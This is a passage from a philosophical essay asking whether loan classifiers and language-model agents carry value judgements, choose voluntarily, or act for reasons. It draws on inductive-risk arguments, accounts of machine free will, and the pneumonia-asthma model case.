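By the same formula, a cut-off of t is right only if a false negative is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false positive, so a bank that uses 0.20 acts as if an unpaid loan were four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A cut-off of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms, which aim to minimise the number of errors, implicitly use 0.5. It is also the default in the popular software library scikit-learn, although the library's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns users that the default is "most likely not optimal" for their task.

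Sometimes the costs come with the data. A set of German credit records includes a table that puts the cost of refusing a good customer at 1 and the cost of accepting a bad one at 5, which gives a cut-off of 1/6. Elkan criticises the table because refusing an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not she would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. He is right, and the mistake would distort an estimate of the bank's profits, but it doesn't affect the cut-off. Correcting it only adds a constant to both entries for good customers, and Ling and Sheng show that such a change leaves every decision as it was. More importantly, neither version includes the effects on applicants. A researcher who uses the table adopts the judgement that only the effects on the bank matter, perhaps without noticing.

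A single cut-off also treats all errors of one kind as equally bad. In Elkan's counterexample, a card company values the annoyance of a customer whose legitimate purchase it refuses at $20, and the benefit of stopping a fraud at $20 as well. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the company should refuse a $10 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%. By the same reasoning, a bank that cares about what its applicants lose would need a different cut-off for people who want a holiday than for people about to lose their homes.

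### Jeffrey's objection

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's premise that scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses. He held that their job is to give other people the probabilities. In his example, which Karaca recounts, a doctor is deciding whether to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet is deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a monkey. Both need to know whether the vaccine is free from active virus, but a mistake would be much worse in the doctor's case. If a scientist accepted or rejected the hypothesis once and for all, the verdict would suit one at the expense of the other. A probability lets each weigh the consequences separately.

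On this view, a credit model should only report its estimate, here 0.15, and leave the decision to the lender. A bank that counts only its own losses will refuse the applicant, while a lender that also counts the applicant's losses will approve her, and both can use the same model. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz recommend separating prediction from decision, which has the same advantage.

Despite Jeffrey's objection, the loan program involves a value judgement, because it compares the score with a cut-off and prints a letter. But the objection does suggest that the score itself is free of value judgements. Some engineering advice is consistent with this. Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and bringing in the costs afterwards, though his reasons are technical. Karaca, who thinks values affect how people build classifiers, grants that measuring how well a finished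 model fits its test data is a purely factual matter.

Rudner anticipated the objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has made a value judgement. This seems too quick, because a scientist can report how confident she is without treating that report as a further hypothesis to accept or reject. If she did have to accept it, the same demand would apply to her confidence in the report, and so on without end. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but revives his conclusion partly by looking at the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. For a credit model, the conclusion can also be revived in a more mundane way. Somebody has to accept the model as accurate enough before the bank uses its scores,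 and how accurate it must be depends on what its errors would do to people.

### Values in the score itself

A different reply to Jeffrey is that values help determine the probability before anyone reports it. As Karaca explains, Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also take inductive risks when they accept data, methods and interpretations. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson objects to the idea that values affect only a program's data and the decisions that follow from its output, because this idea overlooks value-laden choices in the program's design.

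The clearest case is training that takes the costs of errors into account. Suppose the bank's engineers want to keep the usual cut-off of 0.5 but make the decisions that a cut-off of 0.10 would give. Elkan proves that they can do this by keeping all the defaulters in the training data and only one in nine of the people who repaid. Defaulters are now nine times as common relative to repayers, so if the model learns the new proportions exactly, the score of the applicant with a 15% risk rises to about 0.61. Her score now combines her chance of default with the bank's view that an unpaid loan is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and a second lender that bought the model would get that view with it.

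Jeffrey could answer that the engineers shouldn't train the model this way if they intend to report a probability. The loan program's own training used the penalties −log(score) and −log(1 − score), whose expected total is lowest when the scores match the true chances of default. That is a good reason to choose those penalties, and it doesn't depend on anybody's interests. Sterkenburg (2025) similarly argues in *Values in machine learning* that although data never determine a unique model, it doesn't immediately follow that social values must settle the choice, because designers often have reasons that concern only what is likely to be true. Sterkenburg nevertheless concludes that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in other values.

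A value judgement can enter through the measure people use to compare models. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, emphasises that someone chooses this measure in advance and that the choice implicitly determines which method will come out best. Suppose 5 of every 100 applicants would default. A model that approves everyone is right 95% of the time. A second model catches four of the five defaulters but also refuses 20 people who would have repaid, so it is right only 79% of the time. The first model is better if the measure is accuracy. If the measure is total cost, and a wrongful refusal costs 1 and an unpaid loan 9, the second model is better, because its errors cost 29 and the first model's cost 45. If a wrongful refusal costs 3 instead, the second model's errors cost 69 and the first model is better again.

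The choice of features can involve values too. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) mentions an applicant who contests a refusal because it depended on the high rate of default in her neighbourhood. Using the neighbourhood may well improve the bank's predictions. Some people would still say that she shouldn't be refused because of what her neighbours did, and if the bank agrees and removes the feature, many applicants' scores will change. Each set of scores could be accurate for the information it uses, and which information the bank ought to use is partly an ethical question.

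### Choosing what to predict

Designers have to decide which outcome a classifier estimates the probability of. Engineers call this outcome the target variable. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, gives the example of a hiring company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Suppose that poorer people tend to live further from the centre of town, so that traffic and unreliable trains make them late more often, and that people with an immigrant background are poorer on average. A program that predicted lateness perfectly would put these applicants at a disadvantage, even if they were better than their colleagues at everything else. If the company predicted sales instead, it might hire different people.

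This value judgement is separate from the one about errors. Wherever the company sets its cut-off, the program still ranks applicants by punctuality. Reporting a probability doesn't remove the judgement either. Jeffrey could fairly say that an applicant's chance of being late is a matter of fact once the company has decided to ask about it, but whether punctuality is what makes someone a good employee isn't a matter of fact in the same way.

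### Norms and beliefs behind a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues separate these judgements from the factual side of an algorithmic decision. They ask when a person should be able to get a decision reversed, and they trace each decision to the decision-maker's ethical norms and beliefs. The norms include the property that the decision-maker cares about, such as whether the applicant would default, and the cut-off, which they call the inductive-risk threshold. The beliefs come from the recorded features and the model. They use "ethical" for any principle that the decision-maker is committed to, whether or not it is morally justified.

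They then define three decisions about the same person. In the loan case, where 1 means refusal:

- The normatively correct decision is 1 if she would in fact default and 0 if she would not.
- The epistemically correct decision is 1 if her true chance of default, given her true features, is above the cut-off.
- The actual decision is 1 if the model's estimate of that chance, given the features on file, is above the cut-off.

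The bank with a cut-off of 0.20 refused the woman with a score of 0.27. If she would have repaid, the refusal was normatively incorrect by the bank's own standards, though it may have been epistemically correct. If the missed payment on her file belongs to another customer with the same name, her score would be about 0.14 without it. In that case, if the model is otherwise sound, the refusal was epistemically incorrect and she has a strong case for a reversal. She might instead accept that the file is accurate and the model is good, but complain that the bank gives no weight to how a refusal harms her. She is then disputing the bank's norms, and correcting its beliefs won't satisfy her. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such disputes aside.

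The boundary between norms and beliefs is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Retraining a model from a different random starting point may produce one that is just as accurate overall but gives different answers for particular people. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse the woman while 30 would accept her. Whichever answer is epistemically correct, at least 30 of the models get her case wrong. If the bank has no reason to think its own model better than the others, it can't choose between them on the evidence. It could choose at random or, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, on grounds such as fairness or ease of interpretation. Under their scheme the model is part of the bank's beliefs, but if the bank chose it for its fairness, it would have picked it partly for ethical reasons.

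### Carrying a value judgement and making one

If the argument from inductive risk is sound, a refusal by the loan program carries a value judgement, in the sense that the refusal is justified only if a certain view of the two errors is right. It does not follow that the program made that judgement. Rudner's title may suggest that it did, because he says that the scientist makes value judgements, and a classifier seems to do what his scientist does. It takes in evidence and in effect accepts or rejects a hypothesis about each applicant.

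The two cases differ over who sets the standard of evidence. Rudner's scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and she makes her value judgement in deciding that. A laboratory technician who follows a manual, and passes any batch of buckles in which fewer than 1% of the sample are defective, also accepts and rejects hypotheses. But somebody else decided that 1% was good enough for buckles, and the technician may have no opinion about it. The loan program is in the technician's position, except that the technician could form an opinion and object. (Who answers for the cut-off is a further question, since the people who chose it may never see an applicant.)

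The program's position would be much the same if it calculated the cut-off itself, because it would need the costs before it could divide C_FP by C_FP + C_FN. Ling and Sheng remark that research on such methods usually takes the costs as given, and that experts may supply them or a program may learn them in some other way. For example, a program might infer from thousands of past decisions that the bank's loan officers treated a default as six times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and adopt that ratio. Nobody would have typed in a cut-off, but the ratio would still describe how the loan officers weighed the errors. Showing that the program had weighed the errors for itself would require evidence about the program that the argument from inductive risk doesn't provide.

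The argument also doesn't show that anyone made the judgement consciously. Rudner said that he was analysing what accepting a hypothesis involves, and that only empirical research could establish what happens when scientists accept one. An engineer who leaves the cut-off at 0.5 because that is the software's default may never have considered whether the two errors are equally bad. Her program will still treat them as equally bad, and if they aren't, some applicants will get the wrong answer because nobody considered the question.

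## Whether a machine can choose voluntarily

The loan program followed a formula when it refused the woman with a score of 0.27. This suggests a short argument that it chose nothing:

1. A trained classifier is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.
2. The same input therefore always gives the same output.
3. So, given her file, the program could not have done anything except refuse her.
4. Whatever could not have done otherwise did not choose.

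The loan program probably didn't choose, but this argument is a poor reason to think so, because its last two steps would also cast doubt on whether people can choose.

### The fixed-function argument

The first premise is true of the loan program only between one training and the next. Banks refit their models as more loans end, and some software adjusts its weights after every case. But the output of a program that keeps learning still depends only on its starting weights, its learning rule and the cases it has seen, so a critic can restate the argument with the whole history as the input. Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020) make a similar point about machines in general in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*. They argue that a manufacturer has to specify a machine fully when building it, and that the machine can later evolve only by rules the manufacturer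 also set. They conclude that it makes little sense to speak of a machine's free will.

The second premise is false of many programs. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so someone who asks the same question twice may get different answers. An engineer could make the premise false of the loan program too by adding a small random number to every score. Two applicants with identical files might then get different letters, but nobody would think the program had started to choose. So the second premise matters little to whether a program can choose.

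The third condition, that the machine could have done otherwise, is ambiguous. Given the applicant's exact file, the loan program had to refuse her. Without the missed payment, her score would have been about 0.14 and the program would have approved her, so it can produce either output. But so can a coffee machine that serves tea or coffee depending on which button is pressed. When people say that a man could have kept his promise, they usually mean that he had the ability and the opportunity, and that he would have kept it if he had wanted to. The loan program has nothing that corresponds to wanting. Engineers can work out what it would have done with a cut-off of 0.30, but the cut-off reflects what the bank wanted.

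### Determinism and choice in people

The fourth premise is the one that also applies to people. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, a woman who lied to her sister could not have done otherwise, given her exact brain, history and surroundings. Compatibilists think she may still have chosen freely. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites a recent survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. They could be wrong, but anyone who uses the fourth premise against a program should be prepared to apply it to people too.

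Some compatibilists deny that a voluntary choice requires the ability to do otherwise. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a room with somebody he has longed to talk to and gladly stays, not knowing that the door is locked. He could not have left, yet he seems to stay voluntarily. When the Church asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he supposedly said that he could do no other. Daniel Dennett thought Luther's choice was free because Luther took responsibility for it. Christian List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

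List therefore keeps the requirement that a chooser has alternatives, and argues that a deterministic system can have them. At a low level, the states of a computer's logic gates determine what happens next. A higher-level description leaves out most of this detail and might include only what the system represents and what it is trying to achieve. Many low-level states fit the same high-level state, and they may lead to different actions. So more than one action can be possible given the high-level state, even though each low-level state permits only one.

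The loan formula illustrates the logic. Suppose a description of an applicant specifies only that she has held her job for four years, has missed one payment, and spends between 30% and 40% of her income on debts. At 30% her score is just under 0.20 and the program approves her, while at 40% it is 0.27 and the program refuses. Both outcomes are consistent with the description, but her exact file allows only one.

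Alternatives in this sense are easy to get, because almost anything, including tomorrow's weather, is undetermined if one describes it vaguely enough. List avoids this problem by requiring the high-level description to explain the system as an agent choosing between options. That makes determinism largely irrelevant, and the disagreement is then about when it is right to explain a machine this way.

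### Agency at a level of description

One response is to stop asking for free will. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define agents relative to a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer has chosen to track. At a given level, an agent needs:

- **Interactivity.** It responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its state without a stimulus.
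- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which its state changes.

Morality is then a threshold on the things being tracked. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action crosses it. This standard is severe for people but easy to apply to software whose outputs are numbers.

To the engineers, the loan program is interactive but not autonomous or adaptable, because it does nothing until a file arrives and its weights stay the same. But a customer who sees only the bank's letters gets offers and refusals over several years that she did nothing to prompt, and she notices that the pattern sometimes changes. At her level of description, the system might count as interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

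*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues against Floridi and Sanders by comparing levels. If a table that the machine cannot modify controls its behaviour, then at the designer's level the machine is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders can accept that the answer changes with the level, since their theory implies it. But whether the bank's program chose to refuse someone shouldn't depend on how little she knows about the program.

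Passing the three tests wouldn't show that a machine acts voluntarily. Floridi and Sanders say that their moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They also claim, in a passage that List quotes, that such agents "could have acted differently had they chosen differently", but this assumes that the agents choose.

### The floor cleaner and the toddler

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, borrow Moor's terms but want a test that an outside observer can apply. They count a machine as an explicit ethical agent, in a particular situation, if it meets two conditions:

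- **Condition I.** A theory that classes some of the available actions as ethical at least partly predicts what the machine does, and predicts it better than any other known theory.
- **Condition II.** Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always take one of those actions.

By "ethical" they mean in line with people's expectations, and not in line with some philosopher's theory.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues illustrate this with a robotic floor cleaner near a flight of stairs where a toddler is playing. One version cannot take toddlers into account, and its maker sells it with a warning that somebody must supervise it. If it pushes the child down the stairs, it did what its programmers made it do, and any blame belongs to people such as the developers or the parents. A better version predicts the effects of its movements and generally avoids such accidents, so the best theory of its behaviour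 is that it treats pushing toddlers as forbidden. Its maker still can't promise that it will never push one. If this version pushes the child, they say it has done something wrong unless it has a good excuse.

If the maker could check every possible computation in a closed environment and prove that the cleaner never pushes anyone, parents would presumably prefer that cleaner. But it would no longer be an explicit ethical agent, because its good behaviour wouldn't depend on autonomy.

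Their formal definitions show the effect of the guarantee more clearly. Suppose the cleaner can stop, go round the child or push. Write G_α for the options that the machine treats as permitted, G_β for those that are permitted under people's expectations, and C for those that the maker has to count as a malfunction. For both the better cleaner and the proven one, G_α and G_β can consist of stopping and going round. The only difference is that pushing belongs to C for the proven cleaner. An implicit ethical agent must have every option outside G_α in C, while an explicit one must have at least one forbidden option outside C. So the two cleaners could run identical software, and one would no longer count as an explicit agent once somebody completed the proof.

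This is reasonable for deciding when ordinary product liability law is enough, which is one of their main concerns, but it works less well as a test of choice. If a psychologist proved that a nurse would never hurt a child, we would admire the nurse more, and wouldn't conclude that she had no choice.

### Unpredictability and control

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues don't define autonomy, but they treat people's inability to predict or control a machine as evidence of it. Nobody can predict the output of a device that uses electrical noise to print either "lend" or "refuse", yet the device has no more control over the result than a coin has. Similarly, a loan officer who tosses a coin to decide on an application chooses to toss it but not how it lands.

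Condition I excludes the device, because no theory of what is ethical predicts it. Surprisingly, the formal definition of an explicit agent doesn't, if one reads it literally. Besides the clause about C, it requires that:

- if the machine treats an option as permitted, it treats all ethically equivalent options as permitted;
- if the machine groups an option with one that really is permitted, that option really is permitted too.

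For machines in which nobody can find such a grouping, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues stipulate that G_α is empty and that the machine's groups match the correct ones. The random device then meets the first requirement because it treats nothing as permitted, and it meets the second by stipulation. If its maker also promises nothing about the output, the device counts as explicitly ethical. They call the formalism preliminary, and requiring G_α to contain at least one option would prevent this result.

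Floridi and Sanders exclude the device because its rules never change. But suppose pressing a button makes the device pick a new rule at random for how often it prints "refuse". It would then respond to a stimulus, change state without one, and change its own rules, but it would still control nothing.

In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino hold a robot morally responsible for an act with ethical consequences when it selects the act from several alternatives and people haven't deterministically programmed the selection. The random device meets that description too. Alaieri and Vellino also emphasise a robot's ability to learn from experience how it ought to behave, which seems much more relevant. In one of their examples, users manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into making racist remarks that its programmers failed to predict. Alaieri and Vellino say Tay is blameless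 because it never intended to offend anyone, so their own example shows that unpredictability isn't enough for moral responsibility.

Conversely, predictable behaviour can be freely chosen. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant, and it is still his choice. An account of voluntary action has to explain why he controls his order while the random device does not control its printout.

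### Explaining a machine by its goals

List does this with three conditions for free will:

- **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Those beliefs, desires or similar states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

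A state is a difference-making cause if the action would not have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. When List raises his hand in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" is a difference-making cause. The exact pattern of activity in his brain is not, because he would still have raised his hand if the pattern had been slightly different but his intention the same. The random device has no state of this kind.

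To decide whether a machine meets the conditions, List asks whether treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour better than not doing so. It doesn't for a thermostat or for the loan program. Saying that the program wanted to avoid a default and believed the applicant was likely to default adds nothing to the formula and can even mislead. If an engineer had typed one of the weights with the wrong sign, the program might lend to the worst borrowers, which we could predict from the formula but not from a supposed desire to avoid defaults.

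List says that a chess computer doesn't have free will because one can describe it as a function from each position to a move. This is less convincing, because there are far too many positions for anybody to use such a description, and an opponent usually predicts the computer by looking for a good move. List admits in a footnote that if stating the function requires mentioning the program's objective, we may still be describing the computer as making choices. It is hard to see why his account shouldn't give a strong chess program a small amount of free will.

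List has also loosened the test. His first draft required the agent description to be indispensable, while the later version requires only good explanatory reasons for it. If "indispensable" meant indispensable in principle, the first test would exclude most software, because anyone with enough time can calculate step by step what an ordinary program will do.

One worry is that this makes free will a result of our ignorance. If a network has free will only because it is too complicated to explain without it, the network might lose its free will once researchers have better tools. List replies that the success of explanations that assume free will can be evidence that the machine really has it, just as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence for gravity. On this view, learning more about the network could show that it never had free will, but wouldn't take free will away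 from it.

In a 2025 article, Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University, applied three conditions for free will, taken from Dennett and List, to two agents built on large language models. Mindplex's *AI agents show signs of free will* identifies the agents as Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional military-style drone. Martela concluded that both meet all three conditions. The Debrief quotes him as saying that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand and predict the latest agents. He means functional free will, which leaves aside whether anyone is truly free, as ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains.

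Voyager is a real system, so it is better evidence than Spitenik, a hypothetical drone that can only illustrate what a drone would need to satisfy the conditions. Voyager sets itself tasks, writes short programs to carry them out, and keeps the ones that work. Knowing that it is trying to make an iron pickaxe and has no iron is more useful for predicting what it will do next than knowing billions of weights.

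Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. They may give inconsistent answers when a user rewords a question, and some critics regard them as "stochastic parrots" that produce statistically likely text. List thinks the question is largely empirical. He cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models' representations of places and times stay stable when the prompt changes. That is some evidence of belief-like states, but it is not much evidence either way about desires. Voyager's overall goal of discovering as much as possible came from a prompt that its designers wrote.

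### The intentions of designers and users

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that computers have no mental states, and that even if some of their states counted as mental, computers would have no "intendings to act". In her view, the relevant intentions belong to the people who design and use them. She didn't think this made computers morally neutral. The designer, the machine and the user all contribute to what happens, and all three need moral evaluation. Alaieri and Vellino attribute a similar view to Arthur Kuflik, that programs are manifestations of human intentions.

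This describes the loan program well. The bank's staff intended to refuse people with scores of 0.20 or more, and the program carries out that intention. They had never heard of this woman, so they didn't intend to refuse her in particular, but a legislator doesn't know whom a new law will affect either.

Voyager is a harder case because nobody intended it to dig in the particular place where it looks for iron. Deborah Johnson could reply that this doesn't mean Voyager intended to dig there. An outcome that designers didn't foresee may be an accident, like much of what Tay said.

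The fact that a machine's goals came from somebody else also doesn't show that it can't choose voluntarily, since people get many of their aims from parents and teachers. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who designs a zygote so that the man it becomes will do a certain thing thirty years later, after deliberating normally. Many people feel that he isn't free. But if determinism is true, his deliberation needn't differ from that of a man whose zygote nobody planned. A compatibilist who thinks the second man is free then has reason to say the same of the first. If so, having a designer doesn't by itself rule out choice, and the case against Voyager has to depend on what it lacks now.

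Deborah Johnson says a machine lacks the kind of intending that comes from freedom. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes her as saying that this intending explains how two agents with the same desires and beliefs can behave differently. This may be true of people, but if two women have the same beliefs and desires and only one of them lies, the difference starts to look like luck, because neither their beliefs nor their desires explain it. Johnson would need to explain how intending gives a person more control than a random device has before using it to distinguish people from machines.

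### Consciousness and feeling

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that each of the standard conditions for moral agency, including free choice, presupposes consciousness. On his view, whether there can be artificial moral agents depends on whether machines can be conscious. A sleepwalker who unlocks his front door seems to support this view, since his movements are organised but he isn't aware of them, and people excuse him.

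List also denies that sleepwalkers act freely, but his explanation doesn't rely on consciousness. He argues that the man's ordinary beliefs and desires, such as his desire to keep the dog indoors, aren't controlling what he does. Both explanations fit the case, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. List defends separating freedom from consciousness by describing a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves as people do but has no experiences. It could meet all three of his conditions. He acknowledges that some philosophers think intentional agency itself requires consciousness. If they are right, his first condition already requires it too.

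A 2026 critique of List, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, cites studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. Emotions such as guilt, pride and regret seem to influence these judgements. This is a problem for List to the extent that he claims to describe the everyday notion of free will. The studies don't show that the notion is a good one, and people asked about imaginary robots may struggle to picture one that plans and hesitates but feels nothing.

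Carissa Véliz argued in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable because they are not sentient. In her view, one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and something that feels nothing cannot value anything. Its "values" would only be items on a list with numbers attached. The loan program fits this description. Its cut-off of 0.20 counts an unpaid loan as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but neither matters to the program.

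People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to hurt others, but Véliz could answer that they feel fear and grief, and that this is enough experience for moral understanding. A better objection to Véliz is that voluntary action doesn't require moral understanding. Aristotle thought that animals act voluntarily, and a dog can voluntarily take a sausage without understanding that it belongs to someone.

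Véliz's claim about valuing is harder to answer. If nothing matters to a machine, it is difficult to say in what sense the machine preferred lending to refusing. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would say that to value something is to pursue it, give up other things for it, and change course when something threatens it. A machine could do all this without feeling anything. Véliz would deny that this is valuing, and it isn't clear what observation could settle the disagreement.

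### Four devices compared

Voluntary action requires the ability to hold back. If the bank changed the loan program to refer difficult cases to a loan officer, the program would hold back only in the sense that it compared each applicant's score with two numbers from the bank instead of one. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs 1, an unpaid loan costs 4, and a referral costs 0.6, including the officer's own mistakes. For an applicant whose chance of default is p, the expected cost is 1 − p for refusing and 4p for lending. Referral costs the least when both are above 0.6, which means when p is between 0.15 and 0.40. The program would therefore refer the woman with a score of 0.27 to a loan officer.

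The last device is an agent built on a language model. Suppose the bank tells it to clear a backlog of applications while keeping losses below a limit. The agent reads files, emails applicants about missing papers and decides what to do next. It also keeps notes, which change how it handles later cases.

| Account | Fixed loan classifier | Classifier with referral | Random device | Language-model agent |
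| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floridi and Sanders | No, at the engineers' level: it waits for files and its rules are fixed | No, for the same reasons | No: its rules are fixed | Yes, if its notes count as part of it |
| Dyrkolbotn and colleagues | No: the formula predicts it better than any ethical theory | No, for the same reason | No, under Condition I | Possibly, if an ethical theory predicts it best |
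| List | No: the formula explains it | No: a longer formula explains it | No: it has no goals | Probably, if it has stable beliefs and goals |
| Deborah Johnson | No | No | No | No: people supply the intentions |
| Himma | No, unless conscious | No, unless conscious | No, unless conscious | No, unless conscious |
| Véliz | No, unless sentient | No, unless sentient | No, unless sentient | No, unless sentient |

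If the fixed classifier's rule, "refuse at 0.20 or above", were called an ethical theory, the classifier would fail Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' Condition II. The theory would predict the program's behavior perfectly, but the bank could then guarantee that the program will comply with it.

List's account is the closest to the working definition of "voluntary". To be able to refrain and to know roughly what it is doing, an agent needs options and something like beliefs, and Floridi and Sanders require neither. On List's account, the two classifiers and the random device clearly don't choose, but the language-model agent might.

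The fixed-function argument can't explain this difference. If the bank's engineers freeze the language model's weights and turn off random word selection, the agent becomes a fixed function too, so the same files and notes always produce the same email. Its behavior may still be easier to explain by its goals than by its weights. The engineers could test this by changing its instructions, for example from limiting losses to helping as many first-time buyers as possible, and checking whether its emails and decisions change to suit the new goal, however the instruction is worded. If they do, that is evidence of control in List's sense, though Himma could accept the result and still deny that the agent chose anything.

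## Whether a machine can choose for reasons

If the bank's language-model agent changes its emails to suit a new goal, that is some evidence that it controls what it does. But under the working definition, a moral choice is also made for reasons, and it is hard to say when a machine meets this condition. If someone asks why the loan program refused the woman, the answer could be that her score was above 0.20, that she had missed a payment, that people who miss payments often default, or that the bank wants to avoid losses. All four answers may be true, but none shows that the program had a reason.

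### Causes, explanations and reasons

Suppose a doctor sends a man with pneumonia and asthma to intensive care. The causes of her decision include her training and perhaps a free bed. Afterwards she gives the family an explanation, which may be true, mistaken or a lie. Some facts would justify the decision whether or not she thought of them, such as the fact that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The reason she acted on is the consideration that, in her view, favoured intensive care and that led her to send him there.

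A good reason for a decision isn't always the reason someone made it. Suppose a doctor sends a patient with asthma to intensive care because the hospital pays her for each patient she sends there. His asthma was a good reason to send him, but she didn't act on it. She may sincerely say that she was worried about his asthma, although she would have sent him anyway. Most causes of a decision also aren't reasons for it. A bad night's sleep might make her more cautious, but she wouldn't count it in favour of intensive care.

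Alaieri and Vellino hold that ethical decisions must be explainable with reasons, mainly because people can't otherwise judge whether to trust a robot. They also want the robot's acts to result from a process that morally obligates it to perform them. A machine could easily meet the first requirement without the second. For example, the bank could buy another program that has no access to the formula and writes plausible reasons for each refusal. Those reasons would have played no part in the decision to refuse.

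### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

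The rule described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. But the models had no data on patients' treatment, so asthma itself looked protective.

Some made-up numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall, 5 in 100 asthmatics among them die with intensive care, and 25 in 100 would die at home. A model trained on the records will put an asthmatic's risk at 5%, which is accurate as long as doctors keep treating asthmatics as before. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk at home, which is 25%. If it sends asthmatics home because of their low scores, it takes away the treatment that made the scores low.

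An explanation can accurately describe what produced an output and still not justify acting on it. The asthma on a patient's file caused a low score, so an honest explanation of the score would have mentioned it, but the asthma was actually a reason to admit him.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so have looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them change the weight by hand.

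Their caution seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, and it predicted lower risk for people with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says that the old networks had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing. The new model also predicted lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured, apparently because doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. That pattern may improve a forecast, but a doctor who sent a patient home because she hadn't tested him would be reasoning in a circle.

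### Responsiveness to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that an agent is responsible for an act only if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons. The mechanism might be ordinary deliberation or an overwhelming craving, and they consider what it would do if there were good reason to act differently. It must be receptive to reasons, which means that it recognises them in an understandable pattern that includes some moral ones. It must also be reactive to them, which means that it would act on such a reason in at least some circumstances. Someone who would skip a concert if the ticket cost $1,000 but buy it for $2,000 is not receptive, because the pattern makes no sense. A man who knows he ought to visit his mother and rarely does can still be responsible, as long as some reason would get him to go.

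This suggests a test for classifiers. Change a fact that would justify a different output, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes in the direction that the fact supports. Here is the test applied to the woman whose score was 0.27:

| What changes | Score | Letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.27 | Refusal |
| She never missed the payment | 0.14 | Approval |
| She has held her job for five years, not four | 0.25 | Refusal |
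| She missed the payment because she was in hospital | 0.27 | Refusal |

The program responds to the missed payment. The extra year in her job counts in her favour too, though not by enough to change the letter. Her hospital stay makes no difference to anything, since the file has no place for it. Anyone who looked only at the letters would confuse a reason that the program outweighs with one that it ignores, so it is worth checking the scores. (Very roughly, the score shows receptivity and the letter shows reactivity.)

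The direction of the change matters because the pneumonia models responded to asthma, but in the wrong direction. It is also hard to keep everything else fixed, because in the pneumonia records two otherwise similar patients, one with asthma and one without, had usually received different treatment. To compare them under the same treatment, a hospital would have to send some asthmatics home to see what happened, and Caruana and colleagues point out that altering care like this is usually unethical. So the test can show which recorded facts change a score, but the tester must already know which of those facts are reasons, and what they are reasons for.

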